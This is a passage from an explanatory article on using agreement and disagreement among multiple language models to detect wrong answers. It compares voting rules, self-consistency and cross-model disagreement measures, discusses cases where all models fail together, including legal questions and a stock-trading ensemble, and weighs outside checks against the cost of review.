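| 5% of questions defeat every model | 3 of 5 | 949 | 51 | 0 | 100% | 5.1% |
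| 5% of questions defeat every model | 5 of 5 | 725 | 50 | 225 | 77% | 6.5% |

Requiring unanimity removes nearly all the wrong answers when some questions are merely misleading, because at least one model usually gets such a question right. When there are questions that every model gets wrong, the same rule withholds 225 of the majority vote's answers, only one of which is wrong. This raises the error rate among answered questions from 5.1 to 6.5 per cent, so a unanimous answer from this ensemble is less reliable than its average majority vote.

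When a question has more than two possible answers, the three-of-five rule can also give no answer, for example when the votes split two, two and one. Tieman and Markou therefore count unanswered questions separately from right and wrong answers.

Lost stiffness in a composite can warn of a later break, but a split vote in an ensemble concerns only the question being voted on. The closest equivalent to lost stiffness is a rise in the rate of disagreement over time. If five models split on 5 per cent of a clinic's forms in January and 12 per cent in March, the forms have probably changed in a way that the models handle less well. Someone has to record the votes to notice the rise.

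### Several models or one model repeated

Asking one model the same question many times also produces disagreement and is simpler to arrange. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested how far a user can trust a model that keeps giving the same answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants asked versions of GPT-4.1 each of their questions fifty times. The table shows what would happen on graduate-level science questions with four answer options if a system answered only when at least 80 per cent of a model's replies agreed.

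| Model | Error on all questions | Coverage | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Consistency was a useful signal for the smaller model but almost useless for GPT-4.1, where abstaining on nearly a quarter of the questions lowered the error only from 52 to 48 per cent. The larger model gave the same answer more often but was no more accurate. These models date from 2025, and the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. However, when Ding reran 48 of the questions on known versions, the larger model was again more consistent and no more accurate.

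Other models can expose some of these confident mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, scored answers for similarity of meaning and calculated

cross-model disagreement = similarity among a model's own answers − their similarity to other models' answers

Suppose a model names the same city every time, so its answers have a similarity of 1 to one another, but their average similarity to other models' answers is 0.3. Repeated sampling would not reveal a problem, but the cross-model disagreement is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the model's answers also had a similarity of 0.3 to one another, the cross-model disagreement would be zero, because the model's own variation would account for the difference from other models.

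Hamidieh and colleagues tested five small models from different companies on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and mathematics. They compared two measures of doubt, the variation in a model's own answers and that variation plus the disagreement between models. Both measures used ten answers per question, with the first taking all ten from one model and the second taking two from each of the five. The combined measure was better at ranking wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones, and abstaining on the answers it ranked most doubtful left fewer errors.

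Comparing a model's answers with those of other models helped most when the model's own repeated answers barely varied and so gave little sign of error. Among the 5 per cent of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones differed significantly more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ considerably, so disagreement about a summary is weaker evidence of a mistake.

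The Colombian law test gives a rough idea of how many errors disagreement can catch. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions, and all were wrong on five. An ensemble that answered only when every model agreed would have answered at most 100 questions and got at most five wrong. That is an error rate of 5 per cent or less, compared with about 16 per cent for the majority vote on all the questions. But the ensemble would have withheld answers to at least two thirds of the questions, including roughly 160 that the majority vote got right.

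Some methods use disagreement to adjust the answer without warning the user that the models disagreed. In *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models' word probabilities agreed more closely on correct answers to everyday reasoning questions. They gave more weight to models that were confident and close to the others, which raised average scores by 1.3 points for pairs and 2.8 points for groups of three. But this weighting reduces the influence of a model that is right when the others are wrong.

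### When every member is wrong

All of these methods depend on at least one member giving a different answer. They produce no warning when every member gives the same wrong answer, which Tieman and Markou call convergent failure.

When models fail, they often choose the same wrong answer. In the Colombian law test, they did so 87 per cent of the time on average. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, the groups reflected ability more than developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. An ensemble of the strongest models may therefore give the fewest warnings. In a small exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller model sizes.

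*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) describes an ensemble whose models almost never disagreed. From February to November 2026, a trading system queried Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock in calm markets, they all recommended buying in 97.0 per cent of cases. After the market had fallen over roughly the previous month, the figure was still 95.6 per cent.

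Zhang counted a recommendation to buy as correct if the price was higher about a month later. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so by the formula that Kohli used, the three were worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03 votes

The majority vote of the three models was right 59.9 per cent of the time, but would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. Three independent models would reach 64.9 per cent if each was right about 60 per cent of the time, so the vote did no better than a typical member. A rule that gave an answer only when all three agreed would have answered nearly every time and been wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

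The models' shared optimism had some basis, since their unanimous recommendations to buy were right more often than stocks rose in general, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 points after a fall. The figures leave out some disagreement because Zhang did not count advice to hold a stock as a call. DeepSeek recommended selling 205 times, and in most of those cases Claude or Gemini must have made no call. Counting a hold as disagreement would have produced more warnings. The study covers only nine months and one serious fall in the market, so the correlation could differ in other conditions.

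Unanimous error is the closest equivalent in an ensemble to sudden fracture. A bundle of identical fibres breaks all at once, without earlier noise or a measurable loss of stiffness, because no weaker fibres break first. In an ensemble, the warning comes from members that still answer correctly and so disagree with the rest. When all the members give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement, and the vote looks the same as it does on the easiest questions.

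### What an outside check can add

Adding another model helps only if it has not learned the same mistake. An outside check can catch the mistake even when every model has learned it, because the check's result does not depend on what the models learned.

For a program, the check can be a test. Many of the AI agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment used the wrong circle to decide whether three points lay close together. Agents with the same misunderstanding would approve one another's code, but one test on a flat triangle, with the right answer worked out by hand, would expose the mistake. For a physical quantity, the check can be a measurement. If five models misread the same label and agree that a parcel weighs 2 kilograms, weighing the parcel can show that they are wrong.

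A question of law can be checked against a source. One of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data, and only one model in 15 got it right. Reading the ruling would supply information that another vote could not. Looking up references would also catch many errors in longer answers, because only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct, and some did not exist. However, Manrique and colleagues cite a US study in which commercial legal tools that look up documents still gave wrong answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

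Outside checks also have limits. A reference book does not help if the models learned their mistake from it. Next month's price will settle whether a stock was worth buying, but it comes too late to prevent a bad purchase. Other checks are so expensive that people skip them. The Canadian board says that normal practice would be to put full-size hulls through hundreds or thousands of pressure cycles, but OceanGate tested its hull four times. More acoustic sensors could not have made up for the missing tests, because nobody knew what sounds such a hull would make before it failed.

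People who check only the questions on which models disagree will never find a unanimous error, so they should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers. In the example where every model fails on the same 5 per cent of questions, 6.5 per cent of unanimous answers are wrong, so checking 50 of them would reveal at least one mistake about 96 per cent of the time. This would not correct mistakes in the unchecked answers, but it would show that unanimous answers can be wrong.

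### The price of a warning

Most warnings from a strict rule are false alarms because the majority was right. In the example with misleading questions, requiring all five models to agree instead of three loses about nine right answers for each wrong one it prevents. With independent errors the figure is 47, and when some questions defeat every model it is about 175. A reviewer who must check that many correct answers to find one mistake may stop reading them carefully.

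A less strict rule than unanimity can work better. If four of the five members must agree, the ensemble in the example with misleading questions withholds 73 answers instead of 348. It gives 17 wrong answers, compared with 38 under a majority vote and 4 under unanimity, and withholds only two or three right answers for each wrong one. At two minutes per question, a person could review the 73 in under two and a half hours, while the 348 would take nearly twelve. Whether the 13 additional mistakes that unanimity prevents justify the extra time depends on how much harm each could do.

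Running five models also costs about five times as much as running one, if their prices are similar. A cheaper method is to ask two models first and the other three only if those two disagree. When none of the models can answer 5 per cent of the questions, two models disagree on about 9 per cent of all questions, so this method uses an average of 2.3 models per question. It gives 53 wrong answers per thousand questions, compared with 51 for a full vote of five.

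Putting more resources into doubtful questions is not always worthwhile. Ding tested a cascade that used a model's consistency to decide when to call another model, and found it a worse choice than using the mid-sized model for every question.

A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the words are under that model. This takes a single pass, whereas writing an answer takes one pass for each word or part of a word. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, the second will assign the wrong answer a high probability.
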